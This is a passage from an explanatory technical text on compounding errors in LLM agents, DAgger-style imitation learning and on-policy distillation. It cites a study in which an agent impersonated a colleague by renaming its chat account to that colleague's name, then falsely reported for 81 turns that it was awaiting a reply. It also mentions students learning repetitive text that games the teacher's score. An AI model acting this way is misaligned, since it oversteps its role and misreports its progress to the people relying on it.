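An *agent* is a model that acts over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten openly available models as agents on 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. They treated a long task as four short ones in a row. If errors are independent, a model that succeeds on short tasks with probability p should then succeed on long ones with probability p⁴. By this formula, Qwen3 30B should have succeeded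 on 33.0% of long tasks, but it succeeded on 22.2%. Khanal and colleagues concluded that success falls faster than independent errors would predict because an agent that has made one error tends to persist in it.

Their results for all ten models do not support this at the "long" level, which covers tasks of 30 to 120 minutes. The predictions below apply their formula to each model's success rate on short tasks.

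| Model | Short tasks | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
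| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 0.4% | 2.0% |

Eight of the ten models did better than predicted, but only Mistral 24B beat the prediction by clearly more than the margins of error. On medium tasks, which the formula treats as two short tasks, six of the ten did worse than predicted. The results are mixed, and the tasks at each level may differ in ways other than length.

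The explanation has a mathematical problem too. For two steps with the same error rate,

P(both right) = (1−ε)² + covariance,

where the covariance is positive if the two steps tend to succeed or fail together. Khanal and colleagues have the sign the wrong way round. If each step fails 10% of the time, both succeed in 81% of runs when errors are independent, and in 90% when the steps always fail together. At a given average error rate, clustering puts the errors into fewer runs and leaves more runs flawless. It makes recovery harder in the runs that do go wrong.

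Agents' behaviour after a mistake gives more direct evidence. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models tend to repeat a call that has just failed. It also cites a model of repeated attempts at software problems in which a failed attempt left in the context multiplies the error rate by 7.1. Treating the attempts as independent would overestimate the chance of success within three tries by 17.4 percentage points.

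Errors do seem to cluster, but not all of this clustering is compounding. A failed attempt also suggests that the problem is hard, so an agent might have struggled with it even without an earlier failure in its context. Sinha and colleagues could rule out this explanation because they inserted the errors themselves.

### Does the risk of failure rise during a task?

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluation organisation METR measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human fitted the early data about as well as METR's curve. Under that rule, a model that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks succeeds on a quarter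 of two-hour tasks. Ord took this as a sign that the agents of the time were not very good at recovering from mistakes. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord changed position and concluded that the risk falls during a task.

But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can create the same appearance. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant failure risk of 2% per minute and the other half 0.1%. The average success rate is 62% for one-hour tasks and 49% for two-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant risk, a 62% success rate at one hour would imply 38% at two hours, so the risk appears to fall over time even though it is constant within each task. Real tasks do vary this much. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third.

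Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success rates at different lengths cannot settle the matter, and proposed using repeated runs of the same task instead. If the risk is constant within each task, two successes on a one-hour task should be exactly as likely as one success on a two-hour task. In the example above, both have a probability of 49%. If two successes on the shorter task are more likely, the risk rises with length.

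Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. The results for the five strongest models in the older of two data sets pointed to a rising risk. In the newer set, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take. Compounding errors would produce a rising risk, but Zhao notes that one would also appear if longer tasks were harder for agents than their human times suggest. Distinguishing between these explanations requires testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

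*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied task length directly, over 10,664 runs. Success fell geometrically as tasks got longer, as LeCun's formula predicts, but the rate of decline depended almost as much on the task as on the model. Success fell fastest in a cipher task where one wrong early edit invalidates everything after it.

### Which mistakes agents recover from

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. This is close to the worst case in the theory, where one early mistake spoils the rest of the run. In the 95 failed runs they examined, the original fault typically came 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs,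 something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and because the sample contains only failures, it leaves out any run in which an agent recovered fully and succeeded.

*When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 successful and failed runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from only some, and 20.6% where they recovered from none. Easier tasks may make both recovery and success more likely, so recovery may not explain the whole difference. Since agents completed about a fifth of the tasks without recovering from any error, many errors did not affect the result.

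Recovery seems to depend heavily on whether an error signal alerts the agent to its mistake. Writing "8 × 3 = 18" in the middle of a solution produces no such signal, unlike a program crash. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after much trial and error, but lost track of details when no error signal prompted them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) likewise attributes long-run failure mainly to agents not noticing their first error, and less to how often they err.

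By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In May, METR warned that its current tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens on a task of that size and succeeds half the time. Under LeCun's formula, ε must then be about 1 in 144,000. If ε were 1%, the chance of success would be less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. These agents therefore cannot be making errors that are both common and permanent, but their success rates alone are not enough to tell how much they have improved by making fewer mistakes and how much by repairing more of them.

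The achievements of today's agents are weak evidence about how well a student trained only on its teacher's text would cope over as many steps. Developers now train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on states that it reaches itself, and such a student would have had no such practice. *DeLoop* (2026) gives a small example of what this practice can do. It took cases from Qwen3 32B's own runs in which the model had repeated an earlier action to no effect, and trained the model to prefer other actions. The share of runs with such loops fell from 38.5% to 12.9%, and the task success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

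## Does asking the overseer about the learner's own states stop the growth?

Asking the overseer about the learner's own states can reduce the growth in error from T² to T, but only if the overseer can recover from the learner's mistakes, its labels are right in the states the learner reaches, and the learner can fit those labels. The best-known method is *DAgger* (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced for learners that copy an expert.

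### How DAgger works

An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell trained a separate policy for each step of the task. It trained the first policy, ran it to see where it led, had the expert label those states, trained the second policy on them, and so on. Each policy learned from exactly the states it would face, but a task of 1,000 steps needed 1,000 policies, and the result was unusable until the last one was ready. DAgger trains a single policy for all steps:

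1. Start with an empty dataset.
2. Run the current learner through the task, usually several times. In the first round, the expert acts instead.
3. Have the expert label every state along the way with the action it would take there.
4. Add these labelled states to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Train a new learner on the whole dataset.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then keep the learner that does best in validation.

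The first round is ordinary imitation. From the second round on, the learner's own actions determine which states it reaches, and the expert's answers serve only as labels. In the pens example, the student writes 8 × 3 = 18 and continues from there. The teacher's label for the next position might be the first word of a correction.

Step 4 keeps the old data because a learner trained only on the latest states could forget how to handle the earlier ones, return to them, and fail there again. In one of Ross and colleagues' tests, a related method that completely replaced its policy each round was unstable.

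DAgger also has an optional setting, β, the probability that the expert chooses each action during data collection. A developer might use 100% in the first round, 50% in the second and 25% in the third. Letting the expert choose some of the actions keeps the data relevant, because the first few learners make so many mistakes that they can spend most of a run in states a better learner would never visit.

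### Why one of the learners must do well on its own states

DAgger's guarantee comes from *online learning*, the study of learners that must commit to a policy in each round before they find out what the round will test. Nothing is assumed about how the tests change from round to round. The *regret* is the learner's total loss minus that of the single policy that would have done best over all the rounds, chosen with hindsight. A method is *no-regret* if the average regret per round shrinks to zero:

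(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − min over π of (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(π) ≤ γ_N, where γ_N → 0.

Here N is the number of rounds and πᵢ is the learner in round i. Ross and colleagues use the states that πᵢ visits as the test in round i, so ℓᵢ(π) is the average loss of policy π on those states.

With this choice, ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is a learner's loss on its own states, which ordinary training cannot measure. By the inequality, the learners' average loss on their own states is at most ε_N + γ_N, where ε_N is the loss of the best single policy on the states from all the rounds. At least one learner must do as well as the average. If the best single policy errs in 1% of all the collected states and the average regret γ_N is 0.5 percentage points, some learner errs in at most 1.5% of the states it reaches by itself.

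Retraining on all the data so far amounts to choosing the policy that would have done best up to now, a strategy called *follow the leader*. It is no-regret when the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Many linear models meet this condition, but deep neural networks generally don't. For strongly convex losses, the average regret after N rounds falls roughly as 1/N. After about T rounds, it therefore adds about 1/T to the error rate, or a roughly constant number of mistakes in each run of T steps. This result assumes unlimited runs in every round, while the version of the theorem for limited data needs on the order of T² runs.

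Both versions compare the learner with the best available policy, which may be poor. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, likewise notes that the bounds depend on the loss achievable in the visited states and do not guarantee good performance from a finite amount of data.

### From mistakes to cost

An error rate on the learner's own states does not yet say how much the errors cost. For that, Ross and colleagues need the *recoverability*, u: the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If ε is the learner's error rate on its own states, then

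J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

This follows from comparing runs in which the learner acts for the first k steps and the expert finishes the task. The expert takes every step when k = 0, and the learner does when k = T. Raising k by one replaces the expert with the learner at a single step. Both runs are equally likely to be in any given state when that step begins, and the expert controls both afterward. The cost can therefore rise only if the learner departs from the expert's choice at that step, and then by at most u on average. If the probability of a departure at step t is εₜ, the total increase over all the steps is at most u(ε₁ + … + ε_T), which is uTε.

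This proof doesn't have to assume the worst after the first disagreement, as the proof of the T²ε bound does, because the error rate already includes errors in the states that follow. The table shows the bound for a run of 100 steps with an error rate of 1%.

| After one wrong action, the expert can | u | Extra cost, at most |
|---|---|---|
| limit the damage to one step | 1 | 1 |
| limit the damage to five steps | 5 | 5 |
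| do nothing for the rest of the run | 100 | 100 |

Plain imitation with the same error rate on the expert's states also has a bound of 100, so asking the expert about the learner's own states does not improve the guarantee when u equals T.

Recoverability describes whether the expert could recover from a mistake, and a learner that has only seen good runs may still not know how. Spencer and colleagues give a small example with one zero-cost state and several states where each step has a cost of 1. The expert can return to the zero-cost state in one step, but plain imitation can still incur a cost of order T²ε because the demonstrations may never show how to return. DAgger's cost in this example is of order Tε. If returning takes k steps, DAgger's cost rises to order kTε, and if returning is impossible, every method can reach order T²ε.

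What the bound means also depends on how cost is defined. If cost is the number of times the learner disagrees with the expert, u is never more than 1, however dangerous the task. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) describes a racing car that disagrees with the expert only once, when it turns onto a muddy track instead of a paved road. It then drives the muddy track just as the expert would, but still loses the race.

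### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues ran three tests, including the racing game in which a linear model kept falling off the track. In that game, Super Tux Kart, a linear controller steered five times a second from an image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, on a track that floats in space. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Extra laps by the human expert had not helped plain imitation because they were all much alike and did not show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never fell off after 15. With an earlier method that mixed old and new policies at random, it still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

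In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the learner saw only features of the screen. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. A learner trained only on the planner's runs sometimes ended up pressed against an obstacle, a position that appeared in none of those runs, and stayed there. Training on more of the planner's runs did not help. DAgger's learners got stuck in the same way at first, but the planner then labelled those positions, and later learners jumped free. They travelled 2,980 on average, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. Letting the planner take some of the actions in the early rounds raised this to 3,030, possibly because less of the data showed Mario stuck in the same place.

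The third test was handwriting recognition, on about 6,600 words. A model that read each character separately got 82% of characters right. Training it with the correct previous character as an extra input raised this to 83.6%. DAgger used the model's own previous guesses as that input during training and reached 85.5%. The gain was small, but a wrong guess here affects only a small part of the next input. The right label is also always available, because an "e" on the page is an "e" whatever the model guessed before it.

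In the games, DAgger's learners may have benefited from more varied data as well as from labels on their own states. A recent robotics experiment separates the two by holding the number of labels fixed. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to push objects aside and reach a target while the arm partly blocked its own camera. The teacher knew where every object was, and the student did not. With 26,373 labels each, a student labelled partly on its own states succeeded in 87.8% of simulated test scenes, compared with 66.7% for one labelled only on the teacher's states.

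### When the labels are unreliable

A planning program can label any state in its game without extra effort, but people may find this much harder. Laskey and colleagues asked ten students to teach a robot to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then trained two versions of the robot. For one, they gave 40 more demonstrations. For the other, they watched 40 of the robot's own runs at half speed and used a mouse to mark what it should have done. The robots trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, and those trained with corrections about 40%.

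To find out why, the researchers had five of the students label runs they had driven themselves. If their judgement had been consistent, the labels would have matched their original movements. The correlation between the two was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for moving the arm in and out. A person holding a controller sees at once what a movement does and can adjust it, but a person labelling a video has to guess. This was a small pilot study. It also found that the robots' recovery movements were harder to learn, so inconsistent labels may explain only part of the difference.

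Random errors in the labels can nevertheless make asking about the learner's own states *more* useful. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied an expert who sometimes acts at random, and a learner that aims to match what the expert would achieve without those slips. An expert who slips at 10% of steps completes only about one 100-step run in 38,000 without a slip. Demonstrations therefore hardly ever show the late stages of a clean run, and the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the horizon.

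A learner that acts for itself can reach those late stages, where the expert's label is still right about 90% of the time. Repeated queries average out the noise, and Sriraman and colleagues proved that the number of runs then needs to grow only polynomially with the horizon. Their general result assumes that the learner is given the frequency and type of the expert's errors. Averaging would not remove an error that the expert makes every time it sees a certain state, and a learner trained with DAgger would copy it.

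### When the learner cannot fit the labels

Asking the overseer helps most when the learner cannot copy the expert exactly. When it can, enough demonstrations may suffice, as Foster, Block and Misra proved under certain conditions. Laskey and colleagues found a similar pattern on 100 randomly generated grid mazes with a perfect simulated expert. DAgger clearly beat plain imitation when the learner was a linear model too simple to represent the expert's policy, but the two methods did equally well with large decision trees, which could represent it.

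DAgger's benefit may also depend on the information available to the expert. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) compared three experts for a planning task. DAgger brought a substantial gain mainly with the expert that had full information, and only marginal gains with the other two.

But a learner too simple to copy the expert may also be too simple to handle the extra states that DAgger collects. In another of Laskey and colleagues' simulations, a point-sized robot moved through two regions and was four times as heavy in the second. Each region required a different linear steering rule. The demonstrations stayed in the first region, so plain imitation learned to steer there and matched the expert. DAgger's early learners strayed into the second, so the final learner had to fit a single linear rule to labels from both regions and never matched the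 expert.

They also constructed a task in which DAgger can settle permanently on the wrong policy. A run consists of three turns, and the learner must turn left every time or right every time. The expert first turns left, which leads with probability 3/4 to an area where left remains correct and with probability 1/4 to an area where the other two turns should be right. Turning right at the start always leads to that second area.

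Always turning left causes half a mistake per run on average, and always turning right causes one. With enough demonstrations, plain imitation learns to turn left. But if DAgger starts from a single demonstration, there is a 25% chance that the demonstration was diverted. In that case its labels are left, right, right, so the learner chooses right. Every later run then enters the second area and receives the same three labels, so the learner keeps choosing right.

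This outcome is consistent with the no-regret guarantee. In the states the learner visits, always turning right is wrong a third of the time and always turning left is wrong two thirds of the time, so the learner has no regret. The guarantee compares policies only on the states DAgger collected, and a different policy would have reached better states. More demonstrations at the start make this failure less likely, and a learner that could turn differently in different places would avoid it.

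### A task in which asking is useless

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that the worst-case shortfall of order S·T²/N, for S states and N demonstrations, remains even if the learner can instead question the expert during N runs. The proof constructs a task with the following rules:

- In each ordinary state, exactly one action is right, and it may differ from step to step.
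- The right action earns a reward and leads to a new state drawn at random. One state is common, and each of the others comes up with probability 1/(N+1).
- Any other action leads to a dead end, where the learner stays without reward until the run is over.

After N runs, each rare state has about a 37% chance of never having come up at a given step. If the learner meets such a state later, it has to guess. During training it can ask the expert about any state it reaches, but it reaches new states only while it follows the expert's advice. If it acts on its own and makes a mistake, it spends the rest of the run in the dead end, where the expert has nothing useful to teach it. The learner therefore gets the most information from the N runs by always following the expert's advice, which produces N ordinary demonstrations.

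Suppose there are 50 rare states and 10,000 training runs. The learner then meets an unknown state at about 0.18% of steps. If it always guesses wrong there, it loses an average of about 9 steps in a run of 100 and about 33 in a run of 200. Doubling the run length nearly quadruples the loss, even though the expert answered every question correctly.

### What asking gains when there is a way back

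*On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, by Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, uses the same task, except that one action now leads out of the dead end. The expert knows which action it is but never demonstrates it, because it never makes the mistake that leads into the dead end. With at least T actions to choose from, a learner that has only demonstrations is likely to stay trapped, and its shortfall is still of order S·T²/N. To learn the way out, a learner that can query the expert needs to fall in and ask what to do.

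They prove that when the expert can recover, some method of asking it reduces the shortfall to order u·S·T/N, and that no method can do better in general. If the task doubles in length and u stays fixed, the learner needs twice as many runs to keep the same shortfall, rather than four times as many. This fills a gap in the original analysis of DAgger, which assumed an error rate on the learner's own states without establishing how many runs it takes to reach it.

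These results need not conflict with Foster, Block and Misra's finding that asking brings no general improvement over plain imitation, because that finding comes from counting whole runs. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) count labelled states instead. They assume that the expert is deterministic and that the learner can match it. Let R be the maximum total reward of a run, and suppose that a label on one of the learner's own states costs C times as much as a labelled state in a demonstration. Asking then has the better guarantee for the same money if C is well below R/u. If R is 100 and u is 5, that means well below 20. On several of their simulated walking tasks, each 1,000 steps long, their version of DAgger matched or beat plain imitation with half as many labels.

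Li and Zhang also show why combining demonstrations with questions can help. In their example, a walker follows the edge of a cliff, where any wrong step is fatal, and is sometimes moved to a safe slope. A wrong step on the slope leads to a rest area, and a walker that does not know the way out stays there. The demonstrations show the edge and the slope but never the rest area. A learner that starts without demonstrations keeps falling off the cliff, so it learns about the edge slowly. A learner that has seen enough of the edge in demonstrations can survive long enough to reach the rest area and ask the way out. With both sources, it can match the expert at a much lower cost than with either one alone.

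Demonstrations reduce the risk of a fatal step but do not make such a step recoverable. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, note that recoverability often does not hold in tasks where mistakes are dangerous. In their method, the expert takes control during training whenever the loss from the learner's next action would exceed a chosen threshold. Under an assumption about how those losses are distributed, the learner's shortfall grows roughly in proportion to T even without recoverability. But the expert must be able to judge the loss from an action before the learner takes it.

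## How is a teacher queried on a student's own text, and what does it gain?

*On-policy distillation* (OPD) applies DAgger's idea to language models. The student writes a text, and a teacher model scores each token in it. In the best-known comparison, a small model scored higher in competition mathematics after OPD than after reinforcement learning, and OPD took a tenth of the computing time. OPD usually needs the teacher's probabilities, which a company selling access to a closed model can withhold.

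### One round of training

Thinking Machines drew on DAgger for their version, which repeats these steps:

1. The current student writes responses to a batch of prompts. The training program records the probability that the student gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads the responses and returns the probability that it would have given to each of those tokens after the same prefix.
3. The program compares the two probabilities to get a training signal for each token.
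4. An update makes the student more likely to write the tokens with a positive signal and less likely to write those with a negative one.
5. The updated student writes new responses, and the cycle starts again.

For the token yₜ that the student wrote in state sₜ, the signal is

rₜ = ln( p_T(yₜ | sₜ) / p_S(yₜ | sₜ) ),

where p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S the student's. Its average over all the tokens that the student might have written there is minus the reverse KL. Raising the signal therefore lowers the reverse KL, and does so in states that the student itself reaches.

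Here is how the signal might look for the student that got the price of eight pens wrong, with invented probabilities.

| Token the student wrote | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "18", as the product of 8 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.0001 | −8.01 |
| "below", in "18 is below 20" | 0.97 | 0.98 | +0.01 |
| "18", as the final answer | 0.95 | 0.96 | +0.01 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the wrong product. The final answer is also wrong, but it follows from the lines above it, so the teacher assigns it as high a probability as the student does. The scores for the frying-pan question had the same pattern. Reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer would make the whole response less likely, including any correct steps.

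This method also saves compute, because the small student does the slow token-by-token writing and the large teacher scores a whole response in one pass. Each token has its own training signal, so Thinking Machines can train on unfinished responses.

### What changes from DAgger

Each step has a counterpart in DAgger, but the labels and the handling of old data differ.

| DAgger | On-policy distillation |
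|---|---|
| The expert acts in the first round | The student usually trains on finished example texts first |
| The learner runs through the task | The student writes responses |
| The expert names the action it would take in each state | The teacher gives a probability for the token the student wrote, or for every possible token |
| New labels join the data from all earlier rounds | Each update normally uses only the newest responses |
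| Training produces a new learner from the whole dataset | The existing student takes a small step |

OPD relies on fresh scores instead of DAgger's stored data. A student that falls back into an old mistake gets a new penalty for it, which is practical when the overseer is a model rather than a person. Taking small steps on the newest data can be a no-regret strategy if the loss is convex, but this guarantee, like DAgger's own, does not strictly cover neural networks.

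DAgger's expert tells the student how to recover from a mistake, whereas a score for the student's token measures only how unlikely the teacher was to write it. Suppose that after "8 × 3 = 18" the teacher would write "Wait" 40% of the time, to start a correction, and the student 0.1% of the time. The student then writes "Wait" about once in a thousand visits to this state, and the teacher scores it only on those visits. Song and Zheng point out that a token the teacher prefers gets little direct correction if the student hardly ever writes it.

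Getting the teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary does not fix this by itself, because the reverse KL still weights each token by the student's probability. In this example, the forward KL would make the average push towards "Wait" about 60 times as strong. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the forward KL on text the student writes, comparing the full distributions at every position.

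Another remedy is to train the student to imitate the teacher's text first, so that it can already produce useful tokens. Thinking Machines do this, and describe on-policy distillation as choosing among behaviours that the earlier training made possible. Demonstrations served a similar purpose in Li and Zhang's cliff example.

### Scoring a token alone or by what follows

ImitKD (2020) applied imitation learning to distillation by mixing the student's text with a fixed dataset. Two methods from June 2023 then established on-policy distillation for language models, and they differ in how much of the later error they attribute to each token. One of them, Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD) by Agarwal and colleagues, extends ImitKD and can train entirely on the student's text. GKD treats each response as fixed once the student has written it, and compares student and teacher separately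 at each position. This keeps training stable and close to ordinary supervised learning.

DAgger is local in the same way, since it fits the expert's choice in each state however the learner got there. It can therefore miss a decision that works for the teacher but leads the student into errors. Suppose the teacher answers a long multiplication directly half the time and writes out the working the other half. A small student does the same, but its direct answers are usually wrong. Local scoring penalises the wrong digits but not the decision to skip the working, because the teacher skips it just as often. If the student is too small to learn to multiply without written working, penalising the digits won't correct its answers.

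In MiniLLM, Gu and colleagues let each token answer for everything after it. They replace rₜ with the sum

Rₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T,

so the decision to skip the working also bears the penalty for the wrong digits. Minimising the reverse KL of whole responses leads to this sum. Song and Zheng describe a counterexample by Agrawal and colleagues (2026) in which the local signal gives an early decision no blame at all, although the full sum would change it.

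The sum has its own drawbacks, because it adds up the noise from hundreds of tokens and can reward a student for switching to text that is easy to predict. Suppose a student's ordinary writing differs from the teacher's by 0.1 per token, or 10 over 100 tokens, and the student is too small to do better. If it instead starts repeating a phrase, which the teacher would do with a probability of 1 in 1,000, that adds ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the sum once. Both models then assign a high probability to further repetition, so the sum barely grows and the repetitive text ends with a lower total than the ordinary writing.

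Gu and colleagues found that students learned to write repeated, short or meaningless strings to which the teacher gave high probability. They made three changes to the training. They chose each token from a mixture of 20% the teacher's distribution and 80% the student's, much like DAgger with β fixed at 0.2. They averaged the later signals over the length of the response, since a plain sum favoured very short answers. And they calculated the immediate part of the signal exactly, over the whole vocabulary, to reduce noise. With all three changes, a student with 125 million parameters scored 27.4 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. It scored 17.4 without the length correction, 22.3 without the teacher mixture and 27.0 without the exact calculation.

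Thinking Machines nevertheless call the reverse KL "unhackable", because a low value always means that the teacher assigns the behaviour a high probability. The repeated phrases also have a high probability, so likely text is not always good text. Thinking Machines' own method uses only the local signal, which removes the incentive to repeat in the example above, because starting to repeat incurs a penalty of 6.9 that the easy tokens afterwards do not offset.

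Between the two extremes, γOPD counts a disagreement k tokens later at γᵏ of its full weight. If γ is 0.9, a disagreement 10 tokens later counts for 35% and one 50 tokens later for 0.5%. According to Song and Zheng, an intermediate γ did better than full credit (γ = 1), which led to unstable updates and a rapid loss of variety. Thinking Machines tried values of γ above zero and saw no improvement. The best setting probably depends on how often a student's early choices cause trouble that the teacher would have avoided.

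### Does the student's own text make the difference?

The GKD experiments give the clearest evidence of what a student gains from training on its own text, because they vary whose text the student trains on while keeping the teacher the same. Agarwal and colleagues distilled a teacher with about 3 billion parameters into students with 77 million to 800 million. On school mathematics problems, students did best when they trained only on their own solutions, and once the share of their own text passed 25%, accuracy generally rose with it. Across student sizes, GKD improved on the starting student by 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did in news summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic.

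On the summarising task, on-policy training on 5% of the articles beat standard distillation on the full dataset. Thinking Machines used far less data still, training a student on a single mathematics problem with 20 updates of 256 attempts each. The student roughly matched its teacher on a separate mathematics test. All 5,120 attempts began in the same state but passed through many others, and the teacher scored each of them.

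Gu and colleagues measured compounding error directly, using Arora and colleagues' metric. In students trained on fixed text, the excess error kept growing as the response got longer. In their on-policy student, it was much lower and stopped accumulating after about 150 tokens. This is what one would expect from the theory of DAgger, though the student was tiny by current standards and its responses were short.

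Thinking Machines found that a model can get worse even when it is trained on its own text. They had Qwen3-32B write responses to a set of prompts, then trained the same model on those responses with ordinary supervised learning. At every practical learning rate, the model became worse at following instructions, even though teacher and student were identical at the start and there should have been nothing to learn. Thinking Machines suggest that each batch differs slightly from the model's average behaviour and so changes the model a little. After that, the dataset comes from an earlier version of the model, and training on it is off-policy.

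### The savings in computing

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models from Alibaba. The smaller models first learned to copy responses from a larger Qwen3 model, the teacher, and then wrote their own while training matched their token probabilities to the teacher's. For a student with 8 billion parameters, the report compares this second phase with reinforcement learning from a similar starting point. The tests include AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

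| Training | AIME'24 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's responses | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Copying, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

The gap of 6.8 points on AIME'24 is about two problems out of 30. Both methods train on the student's own text, so comparing them reveals little about compounding error. They differ in how often the student gets feedback, which is once per response in reinforcement learning and once per token in distillation. The 1,800 hours presumably exclude the teacher's own training, which included reinforcement learning.

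In October 2025, Thinking Machines compared on-policy distillation with further copying. Their student, also with 8 billion parameters, scored 60% on AIME'24 after copying solutions to 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% in about 150 updates. They estimated that copying alone would need about 2 million prompts to reach 70%. That would take about 9 times as much computing as on-policy distillation if the teacher's solutions already existed, and 30 times as much if the teacher still had to write them. The 2 million is an extrapolation from the student's earlier progress, and Thinking Machines note that progress could stall, in which case copying would take even more prompts and computing.

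Distillation takes little compute partly because the teacher has already found a good strategy. Thinking Machines trained a base model with reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then distilled the result back into the original base model. The distilled model matched its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, using an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. In their account, most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to searching for a good strategy, whereas a distilled model only has to learn the final one.

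The gains are not always steady. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) uses standard on-policy distillation to train a student with 0.6 billion parameters from a teacher with 8 billion, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. In one run, the student's performance improved, collapsed midway through training, then recovered, but was still worse than the teacher's.

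### Teachers made from the student

A teacher can be an earlier version of its student and does not have to be a larger model. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mix of company documents and chat data, the model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. They then trained it on ordinary chat prompts with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. Its instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and its score on company questions rose further, to 41%.

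Li and colleagues use a specialist copy of the student as the teacher. The copy trains on financial, medical or legal data, with a penalty for moving too far from the original, and then scores the student's text. They argue that a teacher teaches poorly, even when it is right, if it favours tokens to which the student gives almost no probability. Their students kept much of the benefit of training directly on the specialist data and scored 4.8 to 5.0 points higher on general tests than students trained directly on it.

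Developers now use specialist teachers to train some of the largest models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for different domains, each first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. It also gave specialists different length limits, so that the final model could offer both quick answers and long reasoning. DeepSeek then used only on-policy distillation where the previous generation had a stage of reinforcement learning on many kinds of task at once. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) names MiMo, from Xiaomi, and GLM-5, from Z.ai, as other recent models whose developers have adopted on-policy distillation.

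With several teachers, a developer also has to decide which one scores which text. A question about the statistics of a drug trial might suit a mathematics specialist or a medical one, and the two may predict different next words. Song and Zheng caution that good specialists do not automatically produce a student with all of their strengths. A student with enough capacity to match any one of them may still be unable to match them all.

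### When the teacher returns only text

Scoring the student's tokens requires access to the teacher's probabilities. Many closed models return only finished text, and some leave out the reasoning behind it. Scoring is also much easier if both models divide text into the same tokens, since a probability for "multiplication" has no direct equivalent in a model that splits the word into "multi" and "plication".

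The simplest response is to train the student to copy the teacher's text. According to Thinking Machines' summary, Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that students trained this way can pick up a closed model's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. But copying can transfer skill when the text includes the reasoning. Thinking Machines' student reached 60% by training on the 400,000 solutions from QwQ-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning in full. Another student of the same size learned from DeepSeek-R1 and reached 86% on the same test.

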